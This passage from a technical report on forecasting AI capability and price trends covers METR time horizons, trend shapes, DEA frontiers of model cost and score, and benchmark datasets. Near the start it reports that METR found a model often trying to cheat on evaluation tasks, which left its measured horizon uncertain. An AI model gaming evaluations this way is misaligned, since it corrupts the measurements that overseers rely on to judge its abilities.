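The intervals are wide for individual models too. METR (2026), a note on the method's limits, estimates a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the old suite, with an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to the note, it is unknown whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because using the same tasks shifts all the models' results in the same direction.

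By June 2026, time-horizon estimates were too uncertain to tell the rival curves apart. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often tried to cheat, and the estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts. Counting them as failures, which is METR's usual rule, gave 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

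Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the exponential trend gives a time horizon of 25 hours in late June if the doubling time is 131 days, or 36 hours if it is 89 days. Taken alone, the first result looks like a plateau and the third looks like a sudden acceleration. The exponential forecast falls within the intervals of the first two results, so the data don't refute it, but they wouldn't have refuted many other forecasts either.

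### Whether growth is faster than exponential

The opposite view is that time horizons grow faster than exponentially. If the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 1,310 days, or about 3.6 years. A curve that reaches infinity by a fixed date like this is hyperbolic. No real horizon can become infinite, so the date is best understood as the point where the formula stops applying.

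The scenario *AI 2027* argued that METR's trend might have this shape. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* finds that claim not yet well supported on METR's own measure, but argues that a measure comparing models with human reliability supports it better. METR had fitted both an exponential and a hyperbola to models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better.

The doubling time has since become shorter, as expected from either a hyperbola or an exponential with a single change point in 2024. Ho and colleagues found such a change in benchmark data. The doubling time should keep shrinking on a hyperbola, but settle at a new value after a change point. METR would need reliable measurements above 16 hours to distinguish the two.

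Difficulty need not rise evenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models without assuming that it does. They used which models solved each task to estimate its difficulty, then compared that with how long the task took people. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of time. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

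On all 12 measures they tried, their approach predicted success on tasks outside the fitted data better than METR's did, mostly because it gave better estimates for models with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. They do not dispute the exponential trend.

Difficulty could also rise unevenly with task length above 30 hours, where nobody has data. Suppose ability keeps growing at the pace that now doubles the horizon every 131 days. If each doubling of task length in that range adds only half as much difficulty as it does now, the horizon will double every 66 days, and the series will look hyperbolic. If it adds twice as much, the horizon will double every 262 days, and the series will appear to be starting to plateau.

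A forecaster can guard against this by also plotting the ability scores from the fit, which don't depend on converting difficulty into human time. In Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, these scores, once rescaled, nearly match the logarithms of METR's horizons. If the two series diverge when METR adds longer tasks, the bend in the horizon curve probably comes from the tasks rather than the models.

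## Forecasting model price and capability by segment

A curve fitted to record scores or time horizons tracks the best model at the time, but many customers buy a different one. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) compared models on data-analysis tasks. At the list prices of 6 October 2026, GPT-6 Astra cost $8.46 per task, while GLM, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, cost 5.5 cents. A customer whose work GLM can do has no reason to pay about 150 times as much for GPT-6 Astra.

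The best choice of model also depends on the task. In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol (2025) calculated the expected cost of getting one correct answer from each model. Small models were cheapest for basic arithmetic, large models for questions that need a lot of knowledge, and reasoning models for complex mathematics, even though reasoning models' tokens cost more.

A frontier can include all of these models at once. Likely segments are top reasoning models, cheap small models and open-weight models.

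### Specifying the frontier

Each product in the analysis should be one model at one reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long a model works on a problem before answering. The natural price input for the forecast is cost per task, because price per token can be misleading. GPT-6 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens, $0.20 per million for input that the provider has stored from an earlier request, and $10 per million output tokens, according to *PCF All The Way Down* (2026). Researchers often assume three input tokens for every output token, which gives an average of $4.00 per million. But in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), 90% of a coding agent's tokens at low effort were stored input and 3.6% were output. With that mix, GPT-6 Sol would cost an average of $0.67 per million.

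Speed works better in DEA as time per task, treated as another input, than as tokens per second. Suppose one model writes 50 tokens per second and another writes 200, so a 1,000-token answer takes 20 seconds from the first and 5 seconds from the second. A customer who sends half the questions to each waits 12.5 seconds on average, which is equivalent to 80 tokens per second. If speed were entered as tokens per second, DEA would average the two speeds and get 125.

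The right output depends on the question. To forecast when a known level of capability will become cheaper, the forecaster can use an input-oriented model with the benchmark score as the output. This model never multiplies the score, so the 100% ceiling is not a problem. To forecast when a more capable model will arrive, the forecaster needs an output-oriented model, with either the odds of a correct answer or the time horizon as the output.

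Openness is a yes-or-no property with no annual growth rate, so it should not be an input or an output. A hospital that has to run a model on its own computers can only choose among open-weight models, so the forecaster should build a separate frontier from those. For customers who don't care about openness, the frontier should include all models.

### Published uses of DEA on language models

Researchers have applied DEA to language models at least three times, but there seems to be no published TFDEA forecast for them. Zhou, Zachariah and colleagues compared 14 models in *Assessing Resource-Performance Trade-off of Natural Language Models using Data Envelopment Analysis* (2022), treating resources such as training time and parameter count as possible inputs. They recommended variable returns to scale because extra training time usually brings diminishing gains.

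*CP-Agent* (2026) comes closest to the specification above. It used cost per problem as the input and the share of programming problems solved on the first attempt as the output. However, the products it compared were different ways of prompting the same model. One of them, CodeSim, was slightly behind the frontier, because a mix of other methods could have matched its score for 4.4% less.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, analysed 318 models on sale in March 2026, using price per token as the input and a quality score from 0 to 100 as the output. Only two models were on the frontier, both sold by Liquid at one cent per million tokens. The average model cost 11.5 times the frontier price for its quality.

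This result comes largely from assuming constant returns to scale. A model at $10 per million tokens costs 1,000 times as much as Liquid's, so it would need 1,000 times the quality score to be on the frontier. But nobody can combine 1,000 weak models to get a score 1,000 times higher. With variable returns, the highest-scoring model is always on the frontier. Du also changed the quality scores by up to 20% and found the same ranking of models, which suggests that the ranking depended almost entirely on price.

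The same assumption affects Du's estimates of progress over time. He found that the frontier improved 4.1-fold during 2024 but did not move between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. Models such as o3 and GPT-5 came out in that period, but they did not move the frontier because it depends on the best ratio of quality to price.

### Which mixes of models are possible

Even with variable returns to scale, DEA compares each model with mixes of others, so the forecaster has to check that customers could use those mixes. For scores and costs, customers can do this by splitting their problems between models. Suppose one model solves 60% of problems at 1 cent per problem and another solves 90% at 10 cents. Sending a random half of the problems to each gives an average score of 75% at 5.5 cents per problem, so a third model that scores 75% at 6 cents is behind the frontier.

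A customer who can check answers, for instance by running tests on code, can do better than a random mix by sending every problem to the cheap model first and only the failures to the expensive one. If the expensive model solves everything the cheap one does, this gives a score of 90% for 5 cents, half the cost of using the expensive model alone. DEA's straight line between two models therefore understates what some customers can achieve.

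Time horizons do not average in this way. Suppose two models have horizons of 1 hour and 16 hours, and a customer sends half the tasks to each. With METR's formula, the overall success rate on tasks of length t is

½σ(β(ln 1 − ln t)) + ½σ(β(ln 16 − ln t))

If both models have the same slope β, this equals 50% when ln t is halfway between ln 1 and ln 16, so the combined horizon is 4 hours. DEA would average the horizons and get 8.5 hours. Entering the logarithm of the horizon would give the right answer for this equal mix, but logarithms have no true zero, so TFDEA can't use them to calculate a rate.

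For time horizons and odds, the forecaster should use the free disposal hull, which doesn't allow mixes of models. When cost is the only input, the forecaster finds the cheapest newer model that is at least as capable as each old model, divides the old model's cost by the newer model's, and converts the ratio into a yearly rate. Any capability scale that ranks the models correctly works.

The drawback is that more models count as leaders. The model that scores 75% at 6 cents is on this frontier because no single model scores as high for less.

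### How fast prices fall at a fixed capability

Several price studies have used something close to this frontier without calling it a frontier. Epoch AI tracked the lowest price per token at which any model matched an earlier model's score on one of six benchmarks. Prices fell by factors of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. The fastest falls all came in the final year of the data, so they are the least certain to continue.

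Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark, which accounts for the extra tokens that reasoning models use. Their largest sample covered 93 models from April 2024 to November 2025, scored on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Across all models, it fell roughly half as fast.

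They then sorted the models into bands by score. The cost fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest GPQA band, but only 1.7 in the lowest. Meanwhile, running the best models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because they were larger and did more reasoning. The forecast cost of today's best performance can therefore fall steeply even as the forecast cost of running the best model available at the time rises steeply.

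Luke Emberson and David Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that prices fell faster overall, by a factor of 13 a year since 2023. They calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. That cost fell more slowly the longer models had been able to reach the score. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, it fell by 66% a quarter when a score was new and by 32% a quarter two years later. Those rates equal factors of 75 and 4.7 a year.

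Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reports much slower progress. His index covers the whole market and uses regression to estimate how prices changed at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token fell by 40% a year (95% interval: 10% to 59%), a factor of 1.7. The entire fall came in 2025, mostly in a few months when new models entered the market.

The gap between 1.7 and 13 comes partly from comparing averages with minimums. But when Zhu tracked the cheapest model above each of two fixed capability levels, the price still fell by factors of only 1.6 and 2.3 a year. Those levels were the median and 75th percentile of models in January 2025, so many models had already passed them. Emberson and Roodman also found that prices fell more slowly at older levels. The choice of models matters too. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, Zhu found that prices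 fell by a factor of 7, or 22 when he gave heavily used models more weight.

Zhu could not establish that the cost per completed task fell. This is weak evidence against the factor of 13, because he had token counts from only one date in mid-2026 and applied them to earlier months. His data on cost per task also included only 14 of the 87 models that set the minimum cost in Emberson and Roodman's data.

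### Which of these are local rates

A local rate needs a fixed position on the frontier. The table shows what each study held fixed.

| Study | What it held fixed | Yearly change | Is it a local rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | A benchmark score | Price falls 9 to 900 times | Roughly |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A band of scores | Cost falls 1.7 to 31 times | Roughly |
| Emberson and Roodman | A score, grouped by age | Cost falls 4.7 to 75 times | No, it is a rate by age |
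| Zhu | Capability, averaged over the market | Price falls 1.7 times | No |
| Du | A range of prices | Price falls 1.2 to 1.9 times | No |

Du defined flagship models as those costing more than $5 per million input tokens and found that their prices hardly followed a trend. But if a flagship's successor costs $4, it falls outside the tier, so the definition hides large price cuts. Du also did not hold quality constant within a tier.

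Even the studies that qualify don't prove that parts of the frontier improve at different speeds. Suppose six levels of capability cost 1 cent, 2 cents, 5 cents, 20 cents, $2 and $50 per task. Each year, every budget buys one level more than the year before. The cost of the highest level then falls from $50 to $2 in the first year, a factor of 25, and by factors of 10, 4, 2.5 and 2 in the following years. Capability improves at the same pace for every budget, but the price of a fixed level falls quickly at first and slowly later because costs rise steeply near the top of the frontier.

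Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a test that supports this explanation. It estimated the longest tasks that models could complete at least half the time while staying under a cost limit. The limits ranged from a quarter to a thirty-second of what a person would cost. The time horizon doubled at a similar pace under every limit, so a single growth rate would have been about right for all of them.

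Families of models can still improve at different rates. Since September 2024, the best ECI score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points among other models, according to Epoch AI. These rates leave out cost, and TFDEA can't turn ECI points into a growth factor.

For forecasts more than a few months ahead, growth in capability at a fixed budget may be safer to extrapolate than the falling price of a fixed capability. The price falls more slowly as the capability gets older, which violates TFDEA's assumption that a segment keeps its past rate of change.

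### The lag of open-weight models

Epoch AI found that open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less. Gundlach and colleagues cite a lag of a few months to a year for open-weight models in general.

To compare how fast open models and the leaders are improving, a forecaster has to look at how the lag between them changes, not just at its size. If open models always trail by nine months, they improve as fast as the leaders. If the lag instead grows from nine months to twelve over two years, open models have taken 24 months to make the progress that the leaders made in 21. Assuming the leaders improved steadily, open models have improved at 88% of the leaders' pace.

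The lag in capability is also a poor guide to price. In November 2025, closed models made up most of the top of Gundlach and colleagues' frontier for GPQA Diamond, but open models made up most of the low-cost and middle part, so they were ahead for customers who wanted a cheaper model.

Prices of open-weight models may be a better guide to technical progress, because any company can offer the same model and competition keeps profits low. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* found that these prices fell more slowly than prices for models in general, and at more similar rates across quality levels. Changing profit margins may therefore explain some of the wide variation in the overall figures.

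Gundlach and colleagues used the open-weight trend to estimate how quickly improvements in software and model design reduced costs. After removing the effect of falling hardware prices, they estimated that costs fell by a factor of about 3 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for this estimate. A forecaster who uses this factor also needs a separate forecast for chip prices.

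### A worked frontier

A small example with real models shows how the method works and how easily it can fail. At the end of April 2025, a forecaster wants to know when a model as capable as o3 will cost $1.25 per million input tokens. The prices in the table come from Du and the ECI scores from Epoch AI.

| Model | Release | Price per million input tokens | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30 | Lowest of the four |
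| o1 | December 2024 | $15 | ECI 142.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | $0.10 | Between GPT-4 and o1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | $10 | ECI 147.1 |

The frontier consists of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the cheapest model, and o3, the most capable. Gemini 2.0 Flash came out 23 months after GPT-4 and beat it on most benchmarks at 1/300 of the price, so the local rate of price decline for cheap models is a factor of 20 a year. o3 came out four months after o1 and beat it at two-thirds of the price, so the local rate for top models is a factor of 3.4 a year. The average of the two rates is a factor of 11.5 a year.

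The target price is an eighth of o3's. At the average rate, a model would reach that price in February 2026, and at the local rate for top models, in December 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 at that price in August 2025, and it was more capable than o3. The forecast from the average rate was six months too late, and the one from the local rate was sixteen months too late.

The local rate did worse because it was based on one pair of models released four months apart. Adding one more model changes the rate greatly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, had an ECI of 144.6 and a list price of $1.25. It was better than o1 at a twelfth of the price, three and a half months after o1's release, which is equivalent to the price falling by a factor of about 6,000 per year.

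Gemini 2.5 Pro also replaces o3 as the comparison for o1, which leaves o3 with no local rate. TFDEA would then use the new average, a factor of about 3,000 a year, and predict July 2025. This is only a month early, but the method isn't trustworthy because it assumes that prices fall 3,000-fold a year. Shott's software discards rates above 10, so it would discard both rates and have none left to average. That limit is reasonable for disk drives but lower than the typical rate that Emberson and Roodman found for AI.

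The ranking of the models is also uncertain, because Epoch AI's 90% intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 overlap. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was as capable as o3, the target had already been met when the forecaster started work. According to its list *Our latest work*, Epoch AI adopted a new statistical model for the ECI in November 2026 that allows direct comparisons between models, which should make such cases easier to judge.

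A forecaster starting from current prices would do better to use rates of price decline from the larger studies. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra's performance on the data-analysis tasks cost $8.46 per task. If the price fell by the average factor of 13 a year, the same performance would cost $1 in August 2027. At the factor of 75 for new capabilities, it would reach $1 in April 2027. Gundlach and colleagues' overall factors of 5 to 10 a year would put the date between September 2027 and February 2028.

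For a capability that has already been available for two years, the average rate still predicts the same relative fall within 10 months, but the slower rate for old capabilities predicts that it will take 17 months. A single rate therefore underestimates the speed of the fall for new capabilities and overestimates it for old ones, at least if the pattern that Emberson and Roodman found continues.

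### Whether the segments are real

Forecasters may choose segments after seeing which groups moved at different speeds. With a few dozen models and many ways to group them, some groups will differ by chance. This is less of a risk with TFDEA than with manual grouping, because TFDEA derives the segments from comparisons between models. But the forecaster still chooses the measures and the models, and in the example above, adding a single model left one segment without a rate.

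Choosing rules in advance helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. Zhu registered his method before the analysis, but he overruled one of his rules and left out August 2026 after seeing the results for that month, when he had to switch to a different data source. Including it would have raised the yearly fall in price from 40% to 52%. He had a good reason for leaving it out and reports both figures, so readers can judge the effect.

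Defining segments by how a product is built also helps. In their study of screens, Lim and Anderson traced separate paths for three kinds of backlight and for organic LED panels, which need no backlight. A maker can't move a panel from one group to another by changing its price. Licence and architecture could serve the same purpose for AI models. Gundlach and colleagues compared open dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them. The dense models were cheaper at low scores but seemed to level off at about 60% on GPQA Diamond, while the mixture-of-experts models held much of the frontier at higher scores. But the mixture-of-experts models were often newer, so architecture may not explain the difference.

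Another objection is that a company can move a model to a different segment by changing its price, but this seems to be a small problem so far. Zhu tracked the same models over time and found that their list prices fell by only 7% a year. In the three months when his index fell most, models already on sale contributed almost nothing to the drop. Companies usually leave the old price alone and release a new model. For instance, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini accounted for nearly two-thirds of the index's fall in September 2025. List prices leave out private discounts, though, so actual prices may move more than these figures show.

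Changes in reasoning effort are harder to handle. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, an agent given only a short description of a software bug fixed it 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort. The same model can therefore compete with cheap models at one setting and top models at another. Forecasters can solve most of this problem by treating each setting as a separate product, if they keep the settings comparable between models.

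The harness can also change a model's cost per task. *Same Context, Different Agents* found that having several copies of a model work together multiplied this cost by 1.7 to 4.0, depending on the group of models. A fourfold increase cancels more than half a year of progress at a factor of 13 a year, so a forecaster who compares old and new models in different harnesses can easily mistake a change of software for a change in the frontier.

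## Collecting the data

Fitting an S-curve requires only a date and a value for each record. TFDEA software needs each product's inputs, outputs and release date, plus the date of the forecast. But a change of harness or number format can look like progress, so the dataset also needs fields that show which values belong in the same series.

### The fields to record

The first table is for chips, with one row for each chip.

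| Field | What to record | Step that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name and variant | Each version separately, such as the H100 SXM and the H100 PCIe | Both methods: defines the product |
| Release date | First day on which customers could buy or rent the chip | S-curve: time axis. TFDEA: frontier at release, effective dates |
| Peak speed | Operations per second in each number format | S-curve: performance. TFDEA: output |
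| Measured speed | Result on a standard job, with the software version | Both methods: replaces peak speed |
| Memory | Size and bandwidth | TFDEA: outputs |
| Link speed | Rate of data transfer to other chips | TFDEA: output for training chips |
| Power | Watts at full load | S-curve: operations per joule. TFDEA: input |
| Price | Price at release, and whether it is a list price, a reported sale or an estimated cost | S-curve: compute per dollar. TFDEA: input |
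| Family and purpose | Maker, architecture, training or inference | TFDEA: checking what each segment contains |
| Source and error range | One for each number | S-curve: weight of each point. TFDEA: repeating the analysis with altered values |

The second table is for models. It needs one row for every combination of model, reasoning effort and benchmark.

| Field | What to record | Step that uses it |
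|---|---|---|
| Model and reasoning effort | Exact version and setting | Both methods: defines the product |
| Dates | First public access, and withdrawal | S-curve: time axis. TFDEA: frontier at release, effective dates |
| Benchmark and harness | Version of each | Both methods: decides which scores share a series |
| Score | Right answers, number of items, number of runs | S-curve: performance and weight of each point. TFDEA: output |
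| Floor and ceiling | Score from guessing, share of sound items | S-curve: fixes the floor and ceiling. TFDEA: conversion to odds |
| Task results | Success or failure of each run, and the human time for each task | Both methods: estimating the time horizon |
| Cost and time per task | Dollars and seconds | TFDEA: inputs |
| Tokens per task | New input, stored input and output | TFDEA: recalculating the cost when prices change |
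| Licence and architecture | Open or closed weights, dense or mixture-of-experts | TFDEA: separate frontiers, checking segments |
| Training compute | Total operations, with an error range | S-curve: horizontal axis, if it shows effort instead of time |

### Superseded and unsuccessful products

TFDEA can calculate a rate of change only from a product that was once on the frontier and later fell behind it. A list of models on sale today contains few such products, because companies withdraw old models. Forecasters therefore must save prices and scores while a product is still available, or search for them in archives later.

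Commercial failures belong in the dataset too. Suppose two chips were on the frontier in 2020, in different segments. By 2021, newer chips were twice as good as the first, which gives an annual rate of 2.0. Few customers bought the second chip, and its rivals took until 2022 to beat it by 20%, which gives an annual rate of 1.10. The average rate is 1.55, but a forecaster who left out the failure would use 2.0.

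A product that was already behind the frontier at its release doesn't affect the rate, but it is still useful for testing forecasts.

Public databases tend to favour successful products. Epoch AI classifies a chip as machine-learning hardware if a developer trained a notable model on it or a major cloud company rents it out for such work, so a chip that found few customers may be missing. A model can qualify as notable if, for example, it has over 5,000 citations or cost more than $1 million to train. Only 30% of the models in the database meet any of the notability criteria, so a forecaster should start from the full list.

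### The existing databases

Epoch AI has the broadest free collection, including *Data on Machine Learning Hardware* (2024) and *AI Benchmarking Hub* (2024). Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, tracks the scores, prices and speeds of commercial models. The industry group MLCommons runs MLPerf, a set of standard training and inference jobs for which chip makers and cloud companies submit results.

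| Database | Coverage | Start | Records | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, hardware | Chip specifications and some release prices | Published in 2024 | Over 180 chips | Free download |
| Epoch AI, models | Training details | Models from 1950 | 3,731 models | Free download |
| Epoch AI, ECI | Scores on 59 benchmarks | Models from 2023 | 264 models | Free download |
| METR | Success or failure of each run | Models from 2019 | 41,629 runs on the old suite, 24,008 on the new | Free data and code |
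| Artificial Analysis | Scores, prices and speeds | 2024 | Hundreds of models | Free website, paid data |
| MLPerf | Training and inference speed | 2018 | Thousands of results | Free tables |
| TOP500 | Speed, cores and power of supercomputers | 1993 | 500 machines, twice a year | Free lists |
| Green500 | Efficiency of supercomputers | 2007 | Up to 500 machines, twice a year | Free lists |

Epoch AI's hardware database has a column that lists each chip's highest speed in any format of 8 bits or more. For Nvidia's A100, the entry is 620 trillion operations per second, which is its 8-bit speed and twice its 16-bit speed. For a chip without fast 8-bit circuits, the same column gives the 16-bit speed, so a trend fitted to these figures partly reflects the switch from 16-bit to 8-bit formats. The database also has separate columns for individual formats, which avoid this problem, but none covers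 8-bit or 4-bit floating-point numbers. Forecasters have to get those speeds for recent chips from the makers' specifications.

Some release dates in the model database are imprecise, because Epoch AI enters 1 July when it knows only the year. Suppose a 2025 model is dated this way, and a model released at the start of 2026 is twice as good. The recorded gap is half a year, so the calculated rate of change is a factor of 4 a year. The correct factor is 2 if the older model came out at the start of January 2025, and 16 if it came out at the start of October. Forecasters should look up the exact release date of every product used to calculate a rate.

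The benchmark data combine Epoch AI's own tests with scores from developers and other organisations, which can disagree. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Formatting can also distort scores. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on the same test, below the 25% expected from guessing, because a right answer in the wrong format scores zero. The usual adjustment for guessing makes its score negative, so it can't be converted to meaningful odds.

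The ECI is difficult to match with prices because Epoch AI uses a model's highest score on each benchmark, whatever the reasoning effort. A model's ECI may therefore combine results from several settings with different costs, in which case no single cost per task corresponds to it.

Each row of METR's data describes one attempt and gives the model, the task, whether the attempt succeeded and how long the task takes a person. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that the two releases share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so they are not independent tests of a result. Nguyen and Fithian report that the 228 tasks in the new release belong to only 79 families of related tasks. In September 2026, METR still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon.

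Artificial Analysis has revised its index several times, so scores from different versions can't be treated as a single series. MLPerf also replaces old benchmark tests with new ones. Companies choose which systems to submit to MLPerf, so weak chips rarely appear in its results. MLPerf doesn't publish prices.

TOP500 has the longest record, but its power figures need checking. In the first 100 entries of the June 2013 list, seven machines have no power figure and one machine, JUQUEEN, appears twice. Some other figures look like estimates. Four machines are listed as drawing exactly 75 watts per core, allowing for rounding. One of them belonged to the US Air Force Research Laboratory, which also had a larger machine of the same make and with the same processor that drew 22 watts per core. A forecaster who used the 75-watt figure would probably underestimate the smaller machine's efficiency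 by a factor of more than three. The Green500 uses power figures to rank machines, so errors in those figures also affect its rankings.

### What is missing

None of these databases records what customers paid. Epoch AI's release prices for chips leave out bulk discounts, and list prices for models leave out private discounts.

Data on the cost of whole systems are also scarce. The closest substitute is a dataset of Epoch AI's estimated costs and power draws for more than 500 computing clusters. But an estimate that multiplies the number of chips by a standard price can't show whether networking or buildings have become cheaper.

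Training compute is mostly unknown for the leading closed models of 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. The model database lists training compute for 38% of models and training cost for only 6%.

Many of the compute figures are estimates. Epoch AI rates their reliability in three grades, with 90% intervals of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, so a 31-fold error equals more than two years of growth. Epoch infers some figures from benchmark scores. A forecaster studying how scores depend on compute has to exclude these, because otherwise the results will partly reproduce the formula used to infer them.

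Repeated runs are less common than they should be. Epoch runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and eight times on MATH Level 5, and METR launches six runs for each task, but developers often publish a single score without an error bar. Repeating a run shows how much a model's answers vary, but not how much its score would change with other questions of the same kind. For a score of 50% on a 50-question test, the standard error from the choice of questions is about 7 points, however many times the tester repeats the run.

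Human times for long tasks are the hardest missing data to collect, because they require paying skilled people for days of work. METR usually gets about four attempts per task and takes the geometric mean of the successful ones. If 80% of individual times are within a factor of three of the true length, the geometric mean of four successful attempts should be within a factor of 1.7 about 80% of the time.

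These times may also be biased. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that counting only successes makes tasks look too short, because people who fail are often the ones who would have needed longest. But METR thinks its times probably overstate what an expert would need, because the people it hires don't know the project beforehand. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its own peers.

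A bias that changes all times by the same proportion would not affect the doubling time, but one that grows with task length is more serious. Counting only successes could cause such a bias if people fail long tasks more often.

### When a new measurement breaks the series

The harness alone can change a score greatly. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, which treats all developers' models alike, and 99.9% on a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model keeps in view. On a test with a slope of 4, this difference in log-odds would equal about three years of progress at 0.55 capability units a year.

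Results from the standard harness are better for comparing models. Results from each developer's best harness are better for forecasting what customers can achieve, but only if older models also have results from their developers' best harnesses.

Correcting a benchmark causes a different kind of break in the data. Epoch AI reports that the original FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% in Tier 4. After the usual rescaling, a score of 5% on the original Tier 4 becomes 8%, and 55% becomes 92%. Joining uncorrected old scores to scores on the new version would create a false jump, largest for the best models.

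In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to its test suite, removed 15 and updated 53. It also replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. The time horizon grew 26-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the old suite and 61-fold on the new one. Combining GPT-4's figure from the old suite with GPT-5's figure from the new one would give 40-fold growth, which matches neither suite.

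To separate the effect of the new software, Inspect, from that of the new tasks, METR first ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes under Inspect, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR then ran three models on the new tasks with both programs and found very small differences. It concluded that the new software accounted for a relatively small share of the overall change.

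Another break in the series came in November 2026, when METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not find any of the designs useful. Results on these tasks can't simply extend a series that consists mostly of automatically scored software tasks.

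### Linking the old series to the new one

When a benchmark changes version, running old models on the new version connects the two series, because those models then have results on both. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Its published comparison gives the old and new estimates for seven of them, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5.

The simplest link is a constant factor. For these seven models, the time horizon on the new suite is on average 0.96 times the old one, but some individual models changed much more, in both directions. The time horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

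A better link lets the change depend on the model's level. A straight line through the logarithms of the seven pairs gives

new horizon = 0.35 × (old horizon)^1.26

with both horizons in minutes. The exponent is above 1, so the new suite spreads the models further apart and makes progress look faster.

This formula can convert results for models that METR did not re-run. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 173 minutes on the old suite, which becomes about 230 minutes on the new one. The 95% interval for the conversion runs from about 110 to 480 minutes, because seven models are too few to estimate the relationship precisely. A forecaster should therefore give converted values less weight than direct measurements. Applying the formula to models much weaker than GPT-4 would be even riskier, because none of the seven is in that range.

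METR had no new results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, partly because testing them would have required substantial changes to the harness. For its trend since 2019, METR added these models' old estimates to the new series without converting them. If their estimates would have fallen on the new suite, as GPT-4's did, METR's doubling time of 196 days slightly understates the speed of progress over the whole period.

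Forecasters should ideally run a link before a developer withdraws the old models. METR tested an early version of GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks while it still could, using the old software. The linking models should span the whole range of capability, because forecasters can't tell from several models of similar strength whether the new version stretches the scale.

The ECI links benchmarks automatically through the models they have in common, and it treats the two versions of FrontierMath as separate benchmarks. When a model has scores on both versions, Epoch uses only the score on the corrected one. The two versions therefore have no models in common and are linked only through other benchmarks.

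The index also changes. Its documentation once gave the number of benchmarks as 41 and later as 59, and each new fit can change the score of every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which Epoch AI uses to fix the scale. A forecaster should download all the scores on the same day and keep a copy, because scores from different versions of the index may not be comparable.

### How many superseded products a segment needs

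The number of records in a dataset can greatly overstate how much information it holds about progress. The first 100 entries of the June 2013 TOP500 list include 18 machines in the Blue Gene segment, but they come from only two generations. Sixteen are Blue Gene/Q machines, all with an efficiency of about 2.18 gigaflops per watt, and two are from the previous generation, Blue Gene/P, at about 0.37. The 18 machines therefore show only one step of progress, and the forecaster would need older lists to find more.

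The METR data contain more steps than the chip data. Of the models on the new suite in January 2026, 11 had set a record at their release, and newer models had beaten ten of those. Splitting those ten evenly between two segments would give each segment five superseded models. The small frontier of accelerators in 2024 had only one superseded chip.

The number of products a forecaster needs depends on how much the segments differ. Suppose the rates from individual products typically vary by about 20% around their segment's true rate, as they do for the three flash drives in the earlier example. The forecaster then needs the following numbers of products to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level.

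| True yearly improvement in the two segments | Superseded products needed in each |
|---|---|
| 10% and 60% | 6 |
| 30% and 50% | 32 |

The LCD study had about four superseded panels per segment, so it could have missed even a large difference. The calculation also assumes that the rates are independent, but one outstanding new product often supersedes several old ones, so an error in its specifications affects all their rates.

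### How long a series an S-curve needs

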